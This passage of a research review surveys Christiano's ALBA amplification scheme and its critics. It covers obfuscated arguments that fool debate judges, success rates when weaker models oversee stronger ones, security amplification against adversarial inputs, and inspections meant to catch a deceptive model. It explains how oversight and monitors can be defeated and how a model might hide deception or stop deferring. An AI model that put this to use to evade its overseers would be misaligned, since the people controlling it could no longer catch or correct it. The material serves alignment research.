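Stuart Armstrong objected that alignment can't be separated from capacity. If he is right, the proof has a flaw that lower error rates would not fix. An induction has to prove the same statement at every level, but here the meaning of "aligned" would change from one level to the next. At A1 it would mean aligned in the circumstances A1 can bring about, and those circumstances expand with every round.

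Christiano replied that an aligned agent is one that tries its best to do what we want, a definition that would keep the statement the same at every level. But he accepted that his abstractions were a likely place for the approach to break down. He said critics should ask whether the intuitive idea is good enough to support the argument, and whether anyone could make it coherent and formal.

Christiano had conceded that a learner may fail catastrophically on unfamiliar inputs, and Armstrong said this probably summed up his whole objection. He doubted that Christiano could separate this problem from the choice of reward, because if the reward were not a problem, ALBA would be needlessly complicated. That seems unfair to ALBA, whose purpose is to produce good rewards where nobody can write them down. But he was right that the two problems are connected, because the overseer that provides the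 reward is itself a learned system and has to score circumstances that none of its predecessors saw.

In *Current thoughts on Paul Christano’s research agenda*, Jessica Taylor doubted that anyone could analyse the argument formally with the philosophy then available. To show that amplification works, a researcher would need a model of humans as reasoners with limited computing power. Taylor knew of no such model under which a person who can consult copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, would reliably reach good answers. Even with a model, it would be hard to show that real people fit it. She also noted that amplification makes sense for agents that deliberate, while ALBA aligns agents that learn from feedback, and she suspected that this mismatch caused much of the difficulty.

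Taylor thought that ALBA rested on plausibility arguments, which are hard to act on. It was plausible that amplification would work, that an overseer could be well enough informed, and that a red team could find an agent's bad inputs, but researchers can't build a proof from claims that are only plausible. Christiano replied that he expected to analyse all three with abstractions such as optimization power, without a model of limited reasoners. He no longer hoped for a formal proof, but wanted an argument from plausible empirical assumptions, with very good evidence for each.

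She also questioned the strategy behind the agenda, though she admitted she was caricaturing it. In her account, good actors copy the methods bad actors would use to gain influence, then use that influence for good ends. She objected that power can corrupt people as they gain it, and that most powerful interests don't understand such abstract questions well enough to choose good ends. She concluded that good actors would need methods that favour them in particular. She also thought powerful actors could coordinate, which would reduce the need to match every competitor. Christiano replied that he had never assumed they couldn't. He was concerned about a weak actor who stands to gain from open competition and would join a coalition only on extremely generous terms.

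A commenter asked how anyone could become justifiably confident in an amplified system's reasoning. Researchers could try to understand why the reasoning is correct, but it contains learned parts that nobody designed to be understood. They could also try to show that the system reaches the same conclusions as a group of people deliberating in ideal conditions, but they couldn't rule out rare cases where the conclusions differ.

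Christiano only required an aligned AI to be competent and to help people stay in control while they reflected in whatever way they preferred. He compared this to using a toaster designed by an engineer less capable than himself. If he had watched the engineer work to make sure there were no tricks, he would trust the toaster without any philosophy of toaster design. The participant answered that a learned system is more like an ordinary microprocessor, which may contain flaws and back doors that are hard to detect. Christiano's example also assumes the Oversight Lemma, that watching a less capable designer is enough to catch the tricks.

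### Yudkowsky's doubts about the parts and the whole

The Bootstrapping Lemma, which says that many runs of an aligned agent form a stronger agent that is still aligned, also has problems. Christiano once described an amplified system to Yudkowsky as people who live for a single day and pass around one another's phone numbers, with nobody aware of the whole picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding a word. An agent's good intentions apply to what it understands, so if the bureaucracy understands something that none of its clerks do, it is not obvious how their good intentions would guide what the bureaucracy does with it.

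Yudkowsky asked how agents who know arithmetic, and could learn algebra by the end of their one day, would ever invent an advanced method for training neural networks. He thought they might do it by blindly operating a program much smarter than themselves, but then their good intentions would be irrelevant. Christiano replied that unaligned behaviour comes from specific optimization pressures, so he wanted to start with agents that contain none and combine them without adding any. He was not claiming that a system of aligned parts is always aligned, and he granted that aligned agents can carry out unaligned optimization. He thought the disagreement was about whether people can divide difficult thinking into small pieces, and proposed settling it by experiment.

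Yudkowsky also doubted the comparison with AlphaGo, because the rules of Go determine whether AlphaGo has won, while amplification has only the opinion that the agents eventually reach. Christiano agreed that amplification could do no better than letting a human think for arbitrarily long, but he didn't consider this a strong objection because he expected people to converge on good enough answers.

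Yudkowsky saw a more basic disagreement over whether supervised learning would preserve the needed properties. He thought that gradient descent produces a system that mostly fits its training data but has "weird squiggles", errors on ordinary-looking inputs that a powerful optimizer can find. More computing power would not remove these errors, and an agent that had them would then train the next one. Imitation would not avoid the problem either, because perfectly imitating a person requires more ability than the person has. For example, building a program that a scholar can't tell from a particular Go master is harder than building one that beats the master.

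He expected particular trouble with corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct or stop it. He thought deferring to people conflicts with how almost any capable mind works. He compared a corrigible agent to a superintelligence that believes 51 is prime and never uses its other knowledge to correct the mistake. Such a mind is possible, but developers would be very unlikely to produce one by labelling examples of how it should behave. An agent might therefore learn to defer at a modest level of intelligence and stop deferring as it became more intelligent.

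Christiano replied that engineers would train on the strange inputs the system actually generates, and retrain as those inputs changed. He also thought a model only had to stay far away from actions that people could never recover from, rather than fit exactly, and that many different models might do this. He expected training against adversarial inputs to work with enough data and a large enough model, and he invited Yudkowsky to predict the opposite. The Go experiments support Yudkowsky so far, since new attackers beat every defended version of KataGo. They don't settle the question, because nobody knows how large a network or how much training would be enough, and avoiding a loss at Go doesn't allow the wide safety margin Christiano was relying on.

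Yudkowsky's objection applies to the start of the chain too. Christiano stressed that each new agent would be only slightly smarter than the most capable aligned system available. Yudkowsky thought that the first useful agent would already have to be very capable, and that gradient descent could not align it. If he is right, the induction has no first case, and ALBA's argument does not establish alignment however small the later steps are.

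Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed partly about scalability itself. Christiano compared his aim to writing a cryptography library that accepts any security setting. Such a library takes a lot of work to get right, but then people can raise the setting as computers get faster. He thought there was more than a one-in-three chance that alignment is this sort of task, and estimated that Yudkowsky was more than 90% confident that it isn't. Christiano also saw a significant chance that alignment would need continuing ad hoc repairs, so he could concede this point and still think the research worthwhile.

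### Arguments whose flaws nobody can find

Some of Christiano's later work gave a reason to doubt that even a very strong overseer is strong enough. In AI debate, two systems argue for different answers and narrow their dispute to a step that a human can judge. Barnes and Christiano tested the method with human debaters and judges in *Debate update* (2020). They found that a dishonest debater can often build a long argument that both sides know is wrong, though neither knows where the mistake is.

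Barnes and Christiano illustrated this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is known not to be prime but nobody has factored. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number *X* and none above *X*, and therefore none at all. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can't say which. If it could always pick the false one as the debate narrowed the range, it could factor the number. They did not expect this example to fool a careful judge, who could see that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. But as far as they could tell, they could construct less obvious versions for every physics question they had been studying.

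A debater can defend a false answer by repeatedly choosing a claim that is likely to be true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong, then arguing that the claim supports the answer. After many repetitions, the debater has probably collected several substantial false claims to build on. A judge who checks steps at random will rarely find a mistake. If one step in a million is wrong and the judge checks 1,000, the chance of finding it is 0.1%. An honest argument can be just as long, and a single mistake could ruin it too, so the judge can't reject arguments merely for being long and fragile.

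Earlier, more encouraging theoretical results showed that a judge with modest computing power could use debate to settle extremely hard problems, including some whose full arguments are exponentially long, but they assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic debaters, a judge can essentially trust only what the debaters have the resources to verify. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) traces the difficulty to cases where an AI's own computation is short but the version a human could check is too long for the AI to write out. The debaters must then explore a small part of the long version, and natural ways of doing so allow obfuscated arguments.

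Barnes and Christiano thought the problem might also be an important limitation for iterated amplification. It applies to ALBA because each run of A1 sees only a small piece of the question. If A2 defends a closure plan with a million-step argument, B1 can be convinced by every step it checks and still approve a bad plan. Giving B1 ten times as many calls to A1 helps only until A2's arguments become ten times as long.

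Access to A2's internal state might still help, because that state may indicate that A2's conclusion is false even if A2 can't locate the mistake. ALBA would then depend more heavily on this access, and relying on it can backfire under training.

In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. A prover breaks its claim into smaller ones, and an estimator states how likely each is to be true. The prover then has to challenge one of the estimates, and the debate continues from there. In the RSA example, the estimator could give each half of the dishonest argument a probability of about 50%. The estimator doesn't need to know which half is false, and the prover can't show that an estimate is wrong without finding a factor, which is hard. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest debater can win with about as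 much computation as its opponent.

The proof assumes that true claims have stable arguments, whose conclusions don't change much when the estimates for their steps change a little. A judgment that depends on 1,000 steps all being right is not stable. If the estimator is 99.9% sure of every step and treats them as independent, it can be only 37% sure of the conclusion, which corresponds to the 63% failure rate above. An ALBA overseer could use such a debate where robust arguments exist, which would narrow the gap in the Oversight Lemma for those questions. The theorem describes which strategies win, but training would still have to find them.

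### What happens when overseers form a chain

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how oversight depends on the strength of the two sides, in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*. They had language models of differing general ability play four games in which one side oversees and the other tries to get past it: Mafia, a debate, a search for back doors in code, and a war game. They expressed general ability as an Elo rating, the system used in chess, where a player 400 points ahead should score about 91%. From the results they estimated how often oversight would succeed when the overseen system is 400 points stronger:

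| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Back doors in code | 10.0% |
| War game | 9.4% |

The rates, which fall further for stronger systems, come from a study of nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Engels and colleagues worked out when this succeeds and how many steps give the best chance of success. More steps make the capability gap between each overseer and the system it oversees smaller, but they also add chances to fail. If an overseer succeeded 95% of the time even against an opponent no stronger than itself, ten steps would all succeed about 60% of the time and twenty steps about 36%, however small the gaps were.

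These figures suggest how ALBA would fare if amplification fell short and left the overseer weaker than the agent it trains. They don't refute the Oversight Lemma, because ALBA's overseer is supposed to be stronger than that agent. The games are also harder on the overseer than ALBA would be if all went well, since their players are trying to beat the overseer and ALBA's early agents should not be. But the induction assumes that every step succeeds with certainty. If one step fails, the resulting agent becomes part of the overseer for the next step.

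## Attempts to amplify reliability and security

ALBA builds each overseer from thousands of calls to a weaker agent, so a small failure rate grows with every round. In October 2016, Christiano proposed extra steps to lower the rate.

Reliability amplification is Christiano's term for making random failures rarer, and security amplification is his term for making it harder to find inputs that cause an agent to fail. As an example of a random failure, he imagined that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. If many copies of him work on a problem together, a copy that feels the urge is almost certainly the only one, and the others can overrule it. Adding copies doesn't help against bad inputs in the same way. If a clever argument can persuade Christiano to sabotage the group, it will persuade every copy that reads it.

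### Voting among three agents

Engineers already know how to protect an ordinary computation against random faults. They run it three times and take the majority answer. If each run fails independently with probability *p*, the majority can be wrong only when at least two runs fail, which has probability

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

A failure rate of 1% falls to about 0.03%, and a rate of one in a million falls to about three in a trillion.

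Majority voting helps only if failures are independent and uncommon. If a bad argument independently fools each of three copies 60% of the time, voting raises the failure rate to about 65%. An AI safety textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, illustrates reliability amplification with three copies of a language model that each diagnose the same patient and then vote. The vote would catch a slip made by only one copy. But if the model has learned something false about the patient's symptoms, all three copies will probably agree on the wrong diagnosis.

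Christiano's own procedure is more complicated than a majority vote, because many decisions have no single right answer. Three good traffic planners may propose three different road closures, so none would have a majority. In his procedure, three agents talk for a while and each proposes an action. Each agent then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the system picks at random among the proposals with the most votes.

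If 1% of agents are hostile, at least two of the three are hostile only 0.03% of the time, and Christiano was willing to give up on those cases. Exactly one is hostile about 3% of the time. Choosing a proposal at random would pick the hostile one in a third of those cases, so the group would still fail about 1% of the time. The group therefore improves on a single agent only if the two good agents can recognise a good proposal better than chance. If they let the hostile proposal through in only 10% of those cases, the group fails about 0.3% of the time, which is better than 1% but ten times the rate the majority formula gives.

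Christiano saw several ways this could go wrong. Suppose each agent picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. If the agents with good answers can't recognise one another's answers as good, no vote can get the failure rate below 1%. A hostile agent much smarter than the others could propose something with a flaw they can't see. Long plans are also a problem, because an agent's first step may make sense only as part of a plan the others don't know. If the group takes that step and that agent later fails, the others can't finish the plan, so the agents have to develop a shared plan as they go. Time spent arguing about proposals also leaves less time to think of good ones.

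Voting therefore makes a group more reliable but less capable, whereas ALBA's main amplification step does the reverse. Christiano hoped to alternate them and gain on both counts. Suppose the voting step divides the failure rate by *R* and costs Δ in capability, while the main step multiplies the failure rate by *R*′ and adds Δ′. Alternating them pays off when

Δ′ / log *R*′ > Δ / log *R*.

For example, the main step might add 10 points of capability and make failures 1,000 times as common, while each voting step makes them 10 times rarer and lowers capability by 2 points. Three voting steps would offset the increase in failures and lower capability by 6 points, so each cycle would gain 4. If each voting step lowered it by 4 points instead, each cycle would lose 2. Christiano thought the condition quite plausible but "definitely not a sure thing". He added the voting procedure to his ALBA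 code and moved that issue from the problems that "will fail" to those that need improvement.

### Raising the cost of a bad input

Because voting doesn't help against bad inputs, Christiano wanted to make them hard to find. He measured a policy's security by how hard it is to find an input on which it fails to do even roughly what people want. Security amplification starts with an agent that answers in about a second. Developers combine many copies of it into a single system that runs for perhaps a day and is significantly harder to attack.

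He used "significantly" to mean that each round should multiply the attacker's work. Suppose an attacker needs 100 million tries to find a bad input. If each round doubles that number, ten rounds raise it to about 100 billion. Adding 100 million per round instead would raise it to only 1.1 billion, which an attacker with more computers could manage.

Each round also makes the system much slower. Developers would therefore distil it, training a fast agent on the slow system's judgments, and begin the next round with copies of the fast agent. The process starts with a human, whose judgment has many weak points. Trickery, threats or a bug in the data-collection software may distort it. A model that learns to imitate the human, or to win the human's approval, inherits these weak points. The rounds are meant to remove them, so the agents don't need to become smarter from one round to the next.

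If this worked, engineers could let a secure agent score the options in a very large search, like the one in Christiano's 2018 benchmark, with less fear that the search would find an option that fools the agent.

However, security amplification removes only the weaknesses that came from the human. Training introduces others, such as the blind spots KataGo probably acquired through self-play, and some models may be unable to represent a secure policy. The final agent is at most as secure as the learning algorithm that produced it, and the Go experiments suggest current algorithms are not very secure. The method also can't protect an overseer from the agent being trained, because every distillation step already needs an overseer that understands what the agent is doing.

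### How meta-execution splits a question

Christiano proposed combining the agents through meta-execution, in which many agents answer a question together without any of them seeing all of it. They exchange messages containing pointers to other messages, much as in ALBA's program. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from Ought, a research organisation that worked on dividing up reasoning, gives a small example. An agent asks "What is [300] * [5019]?" and the next agent sees only "What is #1 * #2?" That agent can ask another whether #1 equals 1, without looking at the number, or it can open #2 and read 5019. Agents can also summarise a book this way, with each reading only a little of it.

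The process begins with the question of what the system should do, given its current state and latest input. The answer may be a large tree of messages, so the system turns it into an action by asking very small questions, such as what the first character of the output is. Each agent has a budget of operations and must give part of it to any agent it consults, so the process can't go on forever.

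A lone agent reads whatever an attacker writes, but in meta-execution most agents read messages from other agents that try not to write anything that could make another agent fail. Christiano hoped this would make attacks harder, and tried the idea on several hypothetical weaknesses.

Suppose an agent fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire", and its developers don't know this. An attacker who does know could send the phrase. In meta-execution, one agent reads "not", another "playing" and another "solitaire". Other agents use pointers to work out that the sentence denies that someone is doing some activity, so the group can understand the sentence without any agent reading those three words together. The agents can also vary their own wording at random, which makes their messages to each other hard for an attacker to predict. The attacker then has to create a situation in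 which the agents are likely to write the phrase anyway.

The phrase will still come up by chance in a long enough computation, but voting can deal with random failures like this. This also suggests an answer to a reader who asked where random failures would come from, given that agents usually misbehave in response to a particular input. The defence works only if the phrase is unusual. If an agent failed whenever it read "one more", it would be impossible to keep those words away from it, and Christiano thought it fair to give up on an agent that insecure.

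If an earlier round has trained an agent to read sentences safely by splitting them into words, the next round only has to split a 1,000-word message into sentences. This avoids reading the message one word at a time, which seems far too slow.

Christiano called an argument "unreasonably compelling" if it would persuade the agent although it shouldn't. Splitting sentences doesn't help against such arguments, so the agents have to divide up the evaluation instead. One agent might decide whether conclusion [x] follows from premises [a] and [b] and record the verdict. Another then judges the record without reading the argument. Christiano counted an evaluation as correct if someone who fully understood how it was done would agree that the argument should have been persuasive. If the agents accept a bad argument, one of the verdicts may have been wrong, in which case a further round can split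 that step too.

The record could also mislead whoever judges it. An attacker might construct an argument that persuades the agents, then persuades the next agent who reads the record of their evaluation, and so on at every level. Extra rounds would then make an attack no harder than finding that one argument. Christiano found it very hard to think of a plausible example, and he wasn't sure that an argument that survived so much scrutiny should be called unreasonable. The obfuscated arguments that he and Barnes described in 2020 may be an example, since a judge will rarely find their flaws.

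Some judgments, such as a person's immediate reaction to a thought experiment, can't be divided. For these, he suggested asking about many random variants of the thought experiment and treating the reaction as one piece of evidence among others.

### Why the simplest attack should become more complex

Christiano later gave a more precise argument that splitting questions should improve security. It needs a measure of how complex a query is. He imagined picking queries at random by any strategies that weren't actively evil, such as typing random characters or asking about events in his own life. Half the time, he would pick a random query and then choose one of the smaller questions that come up in answering it. If µ(*Q*) is the chance that this process produces the query *Q*, the complexity of *Q* is

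*k*(*Q*) = −log µ(*Q*).

Complexity is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2, and each extra bit means the query is half as likely. A query that comes up once in 1,024 tries has a complexity of 10 bits.

Let *k*₁ be the complexity of the simplest query that makes a single agent fail, and let *k*₀ be the level at which queries become too simple to split any further. The argument goes as follows:

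1. Every query more complex than *k*₀ splits into simpler ones.
2. Every query at or below *k*₀ is safe, so *k*₁ is greater than *k*₀.
3. If an attacker sends a group the simplest query that defeats one agent, the group splits it into queries simpler than *k*₁, which are safe.
4. The simplest attack on the group is therefore more complex than *k*₁.

A much more complex query might still produce a dangerous piece, so developers would distil the group into a single agent and repeat the process. Christiano hoped that eventually the simplest attack would be too complex for anyone to find.

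Whether the pieces really are simpler depends on how much they reveal about the original. Suppose that answering any query involves *N* smaller ones, and that *Q*′ is one of those that come up in answering *Q*. The random process can reach *Q*′ by picking *Q*, deciding to take a smaller question (a chance of ½), and choosing *Q*′ from the *N* available (a chance of 1/*N*). It can also reach *Q*′ through any other query that leads to it. Adding these up gives

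µ(*Q*′) ≥ Σ µ(*Q*ᵢ) / 2*N*,

where the sum covers every query *Q*ᵢ that leads to *Q*′. It follows that *Q*′ is likelier than *Q*, and so simpler, if *Q* makes up less than 1/(2*N*) of that sum.

In Christiano's example with 16 subqueries, the threshold is 1/32, or 2⁻⁵, so someone who sees only one subquery must have less than a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the original question. Each subquery must leave out about 5 bits of information about the original. "When did [a] happen?" passes easily, because it could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression, the effects of the Spanish flu, or many other topics. A subquery that repeats nearly all of the original question fails, because few other questions could have led to it. Dividing a question into more subqueries makes the requirement stricter, and with 1,000 subqueries each must leave out about 11 bits.

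The argument also requires evidence that simple queries are safe. Christiano calculated that a person who writes a query every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 a year, and ten people produce 2 million. They could use a process that generates many queries at once, and test only the ones that look like possible attacks. He suspected that a little deliberate effort would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling. He therefore thought it would be easy to test whether 100 million random queries contain an attack on a careful, well-briefed overseer, and he would be surprised if they did.

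He felt "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ queries (about 27 bits) to contain no attack and "pretty unsafe" with 10³⁰ (about 100 bits), but he didn't know where between them attacks would begin. If each word came from a list of 1,000 equally likely words, it would use about 10 bits, so a 27-bit query could hold fewer than three words. Real questions are more predictable, so they can be longer, but the agents would still have to do all their thinking through short, common questions.

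Christiano was sure that his definition of complexity wasn't the right one and expected to find a better one. One weakness is that −log µ(*Q*) measures how many random tries it takes to produce a query, but attackers don't have to try at random, as Carlini's attacks on image classifiers show. Finding a 100-bit attack by random guessing would take about 10³⁰ tries, which is infeasible, but an attacker who can tell after each guess whether they are getting closer may find it easily.

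The argument also shows only that no individual agent receives a dangerous query, but a group can go wrong even if all its members behave well. Christiano gave the example of a group that asks what the user wants and then asks what behaviour is best according to those values. Both questions seem innocent, but the best way to satisfy a fixed set of values may include stopping the user from interfering. In the comments on *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (Dai, 2018), he recommended that the group instead ask what to do given that these values are its best guess about what the user wants, because a guess gives it a reason to find out more. He thought the people running the system would need to understand which kinds of optimization cause this problem, and that researchers had not yet worked out the theory.

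### What splitting costs

Wei Dai, the cryptographer who had questioned whether Christiano could bound an attacker's strength, pointed out that people can't break some of their own skills down into parts. A translator may have learned from thousands of English phrases and their French translations without being able to explain how the knowledge works. The translator can use it only by reading a whole phrase and seeing what comes to mind, so separate agents who each see one word can't use it.

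Christiano proposed to split the sentence anyway and accept a worse translation. After enough rounds, the system might know no French and recommend little more than consulting a dictionary. He called the result an "impoverished overseer", able to answer only the billion most common queries. A billion corresponds to about 30 bits, slightly more than the 27 he felt safe with.

Christiano hoped that enough impoverished overseers working together could still become arbitrarily good at reasoning. They could then learn French like any other fact about the world, by studying texts or consulting human translators, although they would have to weigh the risk of being misled. This requires a fairly small set of simple questions from which all other reasoning can be built. Nobody has found such a set. Christiano thought that if amplification works well, there is about a 50% chance that it will use a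 set people understand explicitly, and that otherwise it will use a messier one learned from humans.

### Objections from the 2018 prize

In March 2018 Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed, in *Prize for probable problems* (Christiano, 2018). One obstacle he thought might make it fail was that important parts of human thinking may be too big to learn safely but also impossible to split safely. A convincing argument that an aligned AI would always need a constant multiple of the unaligned AI's resources would also have qualified for the prize.

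Dai won $5,000, mostly for extending the translation example to corrigibility. People trying to help someone rely on a detailed picture of that person, a feel for what ambiguous requests mean, and judgment about what the person would object to. They can't explain most of this, so it may be as impossible to break into pieces as a translator's knowledge of French. An overseer that sees only fragments would then take requests too literally without noticing. It could try to learn about helpfulness from people outside the system, but it would face the same dilemma. Long, rich exchanges may corrupt those people's judgment, which the overseer would then learn in its corrupted form, while small, safe questions won't teach it everything it needs.

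Christiano replied that Dai was describing incompetence. In Dai's example, a user asks an AI to make money, and it hacks undetectably into the user's bank, without knowing that the user would think this wrong. Christiano would call the AI incorrigible only if it had hidden the hacking to avoid correction, or had weakened the ways people normally correct it. He thought such deliberate acts were much easier to avoid than misunderstandings. An AI that avoids them, and is also competent enough, might let people correct its other mistakes. He drew the same distinction for the self-driving car that misreads a sign. This answers part of Dai's argument, but Christiano accepted that the AI would still need a certain level of competence, which splitting takes away. Another participant wondered whether agents could see enough to be competent but too little to be corrupted.

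Dai also thought the scheme could be aligned if it split tasks finely enough, or as good as the best AI if it didn't, but not both. Christiano answered that he was trying to match only particular techniques, such as reinforcement learning, and that people who learn from a potentially harmful source, human or otherwise, have to deal with that problem separately. This fits his practice of choosing one benchmark at a time. But a developer whose translations are worse than a rival's will lose customers whichever benchmark the researcher chose, and the rival might be using the same scheme but splitting tasks into larger pieces.

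Eric Langlois won $3,000 for an objection to meta-execution. He pointed out that the framework is Turing complete, meaning that, given enough time and memory, its agents can carry out any computation a computer can. One pointer could hold the contents of a simulated computer's memory and another its current position. An attacker might therefore send a message that the agents end up running as a program. Each agent would do something simple and harmless, such as copying a symbol, but together they would produce whatever the attacker wanted. Langlois compared this to return-oriented programming, in which an attacker who can't change a computer's code takes control by running fragments of it in a new order.

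The objection bypasses the complexity argument, because the attacker doesn't have to corrupt any individual agent. It doesn't prove that a group would obey such a message. Most web servers could run any program, yet their owners can usually stop visitors from choosing which one. Langlois granted that a particular group might not be Turing complete, but he suspected that any group able to answer general questions would be. William Saunders added that the developers might accept this and rely on malicious inputs being hard to find, but the group would then be worse at noticing them, because each agent is protected by seeing so little. Christiano described Langlois's point as a reason to expect security amplification to be harder than it looks, which seems fair.

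The remaining $2,000 went to William_S for clearly explaining a design constraint that should make people less optimistic. Another commenter imagined an attacker who slightly distorts the first agent's picture of the world, with no visible effect until the system has become superhuman many rounds later, so testing the early agents would not reveal the attack. Christiano admitted that each round also changes the kinds of questions the agents face, so developers need a guarantee about questions they can't yet sample. He thought the system could tolerate wrong guesses about what people want, as long as it never did anything irreversible because of them, but he said achieving this might be "the diciest part of the scheme".

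Christiano had already lowered his overall goals by then. In the prize discussion, he said that an earlier comment by Dai had forced him to do so and had ruled out some arguments for security amplification, though he believed that the scheme survived in a slightly different form. In a note added to his 2016 proposal, he also wrote that it was now clear that meta-execution "on its own can't work" but that the basic approach still seemed plausible.

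### Work after the prize

Later in 2018, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested iterated amplification on algorithmic tasks in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. They do not claim in the abstract that the combined system is harder to attack.

Security amplification seems to have attracted almost no further work. Someone who later searched the forum LessWrong for "security amplification" and "meta-execution" found one passing reference in three years, and asked whether people no longer thought the problem was important or had just run out of ideas. Another commenter compared such schemes to a bureaucracy, as Yudkowsky had, and thought that a bureaucracy of well-behaved agents wouldn't necessarily behave well. A LessWrong post linked to Dai's objection as recently as November 2025.

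Christiano suggested in 2016 that people could test the method by playing the agents themselves and seeing whether they could make decisions in pieces without encountering some forbidden idea. A larger experiment would now be cheap to run with language models. Researchers could count how many tries an automatic attack needs to make one copy of a model comply with a harmful request, then repeat the attack on a group of copies that handle the request in pieces. They could then distil the group and measure again. For Christiano's method to work, each round would have to multiply the number of tries the attack needs, including after distillation.

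## Weaker requirements that later researchers adopted

By the end of 2018, Christiano had no convincing argument that ALBA's agents would stay aligned and no working method for securing them. This gives some weight to the complaint, which he had anticipated in *Desiderata for AI alignment*, that a secure, competitive and scalable method would be great to have but might not exist.

### The complaint that the three together ask too much

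Christiano wanted to look for such a method anyway, because it is very hard to say in advance what is possible. He saw no fundamental obstruction, and until he found one, he would put a significant probability on the problem being feasible or "almost possible", meaning that researchers might have to weaken the goals only slightly.

He also thought a fundamental obstruction would be worth finding. Researchers who understood it in detail could concentrate on the difficult part of the problem, and other people could build institutions to handle what alignment methods can't. Which institutions are needed depends on which requirement fails. If no secure method is competitive, developers need an agreement that keeps careful companies from losing out. If every method fails at some level of capability, developers need a way to detect when systems are approaching that level and stop before they reach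 it.

After Barnes and Christiano discovered obfuscated arguments, Brown-Cohen and colleagues aimed for a form of debate that an honest debater can win when true claims have stable arguments. This goal is weaker than making debate work for every question, and it would have been hard to choose sensibly without knowing how debate fails on the other questions.

Christiano's answer is less helpful if research ends with neither a method nor a clear obstruction, which is roughly what happened to security amplification. A government can't do much with a result like that. His answer also leaves open how long a solution would take, so researchers who expected powerful AI soon had a reason to settle for something easier.

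### Hubinger's four criteria

Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) replaced Christiano's list with four criteria: outer alignment, inner alignment, training competitiveness and performance competitiveness. All 11 proposals would build advanced AI with machine learning.

One of them, imitative amplification with intermittent oversight, is closely related to ALBA. A human answers questions with help from a model *M*, and Hubinger calls this combination Amp(*M*). Developers train *M* to imitate Amp(*M*)'s answers. With the improved *M*, the human gives better answers, which become the next training target. Whenever the target changes, Amp(*M*) checks *M* for deception and other dangerous behaviour, using inputs designed to make it fail and tools that reveal some of its internal workings.

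With unlimited data, model size and training time, *M* would end up imitating what Christiano called HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". This is an enormous tree of people, each of whom can ask others for help, who can ask others in turn.

| Criterion | Question | What the answer depends on in this proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Outer alignment | Would people like a model that really tried to achieve its training objective? | Whether the tree of people is aligned |
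| Inner alignment | Will training produce a model that tries to achieve that objective? | Whether inspections catch deception early enough |
| Training competitiveness | Could a team with a reasonable lead afford the training without losing its lead? | Whether a model can learn efficiently by imitation, and whether it ever passes inspection |
| Performance competitiveness | Would the finished system do the work people want from advanced AI? | Whether people can break every hard task into easier ones |

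Outer alignment is essentially Christiano's limiting test, so scalability remains here as a condition on the training objective. Hubinger hoped that HCH would be safe because people do all the thinking in it and developers can control what the people do. He accepted that those people might still follow a bad policy, by accident or on purpose.

Inner alignment concerns policies that score well in training while pursuing some other goal, which the limiting test does not cover. Inspections have to be frequent because a model that is already deceptive may try to hide it. Hubinger suggested that Amp(*M*) could instead check whether *M* is myopic. A myopic model chooses its answer by a fixed standard, such as closeness to HCH's answer, and ignores the consequences of giving that answer. This would rule out deception indirectly, and it resembles ALBA's use of one-step rewards.

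The inspections face the same difficulty as the Oversight Lemma. Amp(*M*) is always at least as strong as any target *M* has learned to imitate. But to keep training practical and the method competitive, *M* has to compress the work of a person and a model into something that takes much less compute. This compression makes the inspections less reliable because, as Hubinger noted, it could make *M* stronger than its targets. Even a weaker model might get past the inspections if hiding deception is easier than finding it.

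Competitiveness can be split into the cost of building a system and its usefulness once built. Hubinger thought imitation would probably be competitive for highly cognitive work such as making decisions, but not for fine motor control. If some work needs flashes of insight that a tree of people can't reproduce, the system will be less useful no matter how cheap it is to train.

Hubinger's standard for training overhead is also looser than Christiano's. If a team is a year ahead of its rivals and alignment adds 30% to a project that would otherwise take two years, the team loses about seven months and keeps a lead of nearly five, so the method passes Hubinger's test. It would fail for a team with a three-month lead. Under Christiano's criterion, a constant 30% overhead would fail regardless of the team's lead.

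The change weakens the security requirement most. An input that turns the model against its users would count as a failure of inner alignment, and an argument that corrupts the people in the tree as a failure of outer alignment. But none of the four criteria measures how much work an attacker must do to find such an input or argument, which is what Christiano had wanted to increase.

### The worst case in Christiano's later research

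Christiano continued to work on the worst case. In 2021 he, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu wrote *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for ARC about how to get an AI to tell people what it knows. In their main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and learns to predict what a camera will show. If a thief steals the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the predicted view looks fine, though the AI may know that the diamond is gone. The researchers wanted to train a "reporter" that would use the AI's knowledge to say truthfully whether the diamond is still there.

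They looked for a method by playing a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and the breaker describes circumstances in which it would fail, including what the training might produce. For example, the builder might reward the reporter for correct answers to questions that people can check. The breaker replies that training could produce a reporter that predicts what a person watching the camera would believe and gives that as its answer. This reporter would answer every training question correctly, but it would report that the diamond was safe when the thief's picture fooled the person.

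The breaker's story only has to be plausible, so a proposal can fail the game and still work in practice. This rule follows the 2017 security standard, which requires an argument that covers even inconvenient circumstances. The game also tests scalability, because the breaker can suppose that the AI has become much more capable than the people checking it.

### Google DeepMind's assumptions

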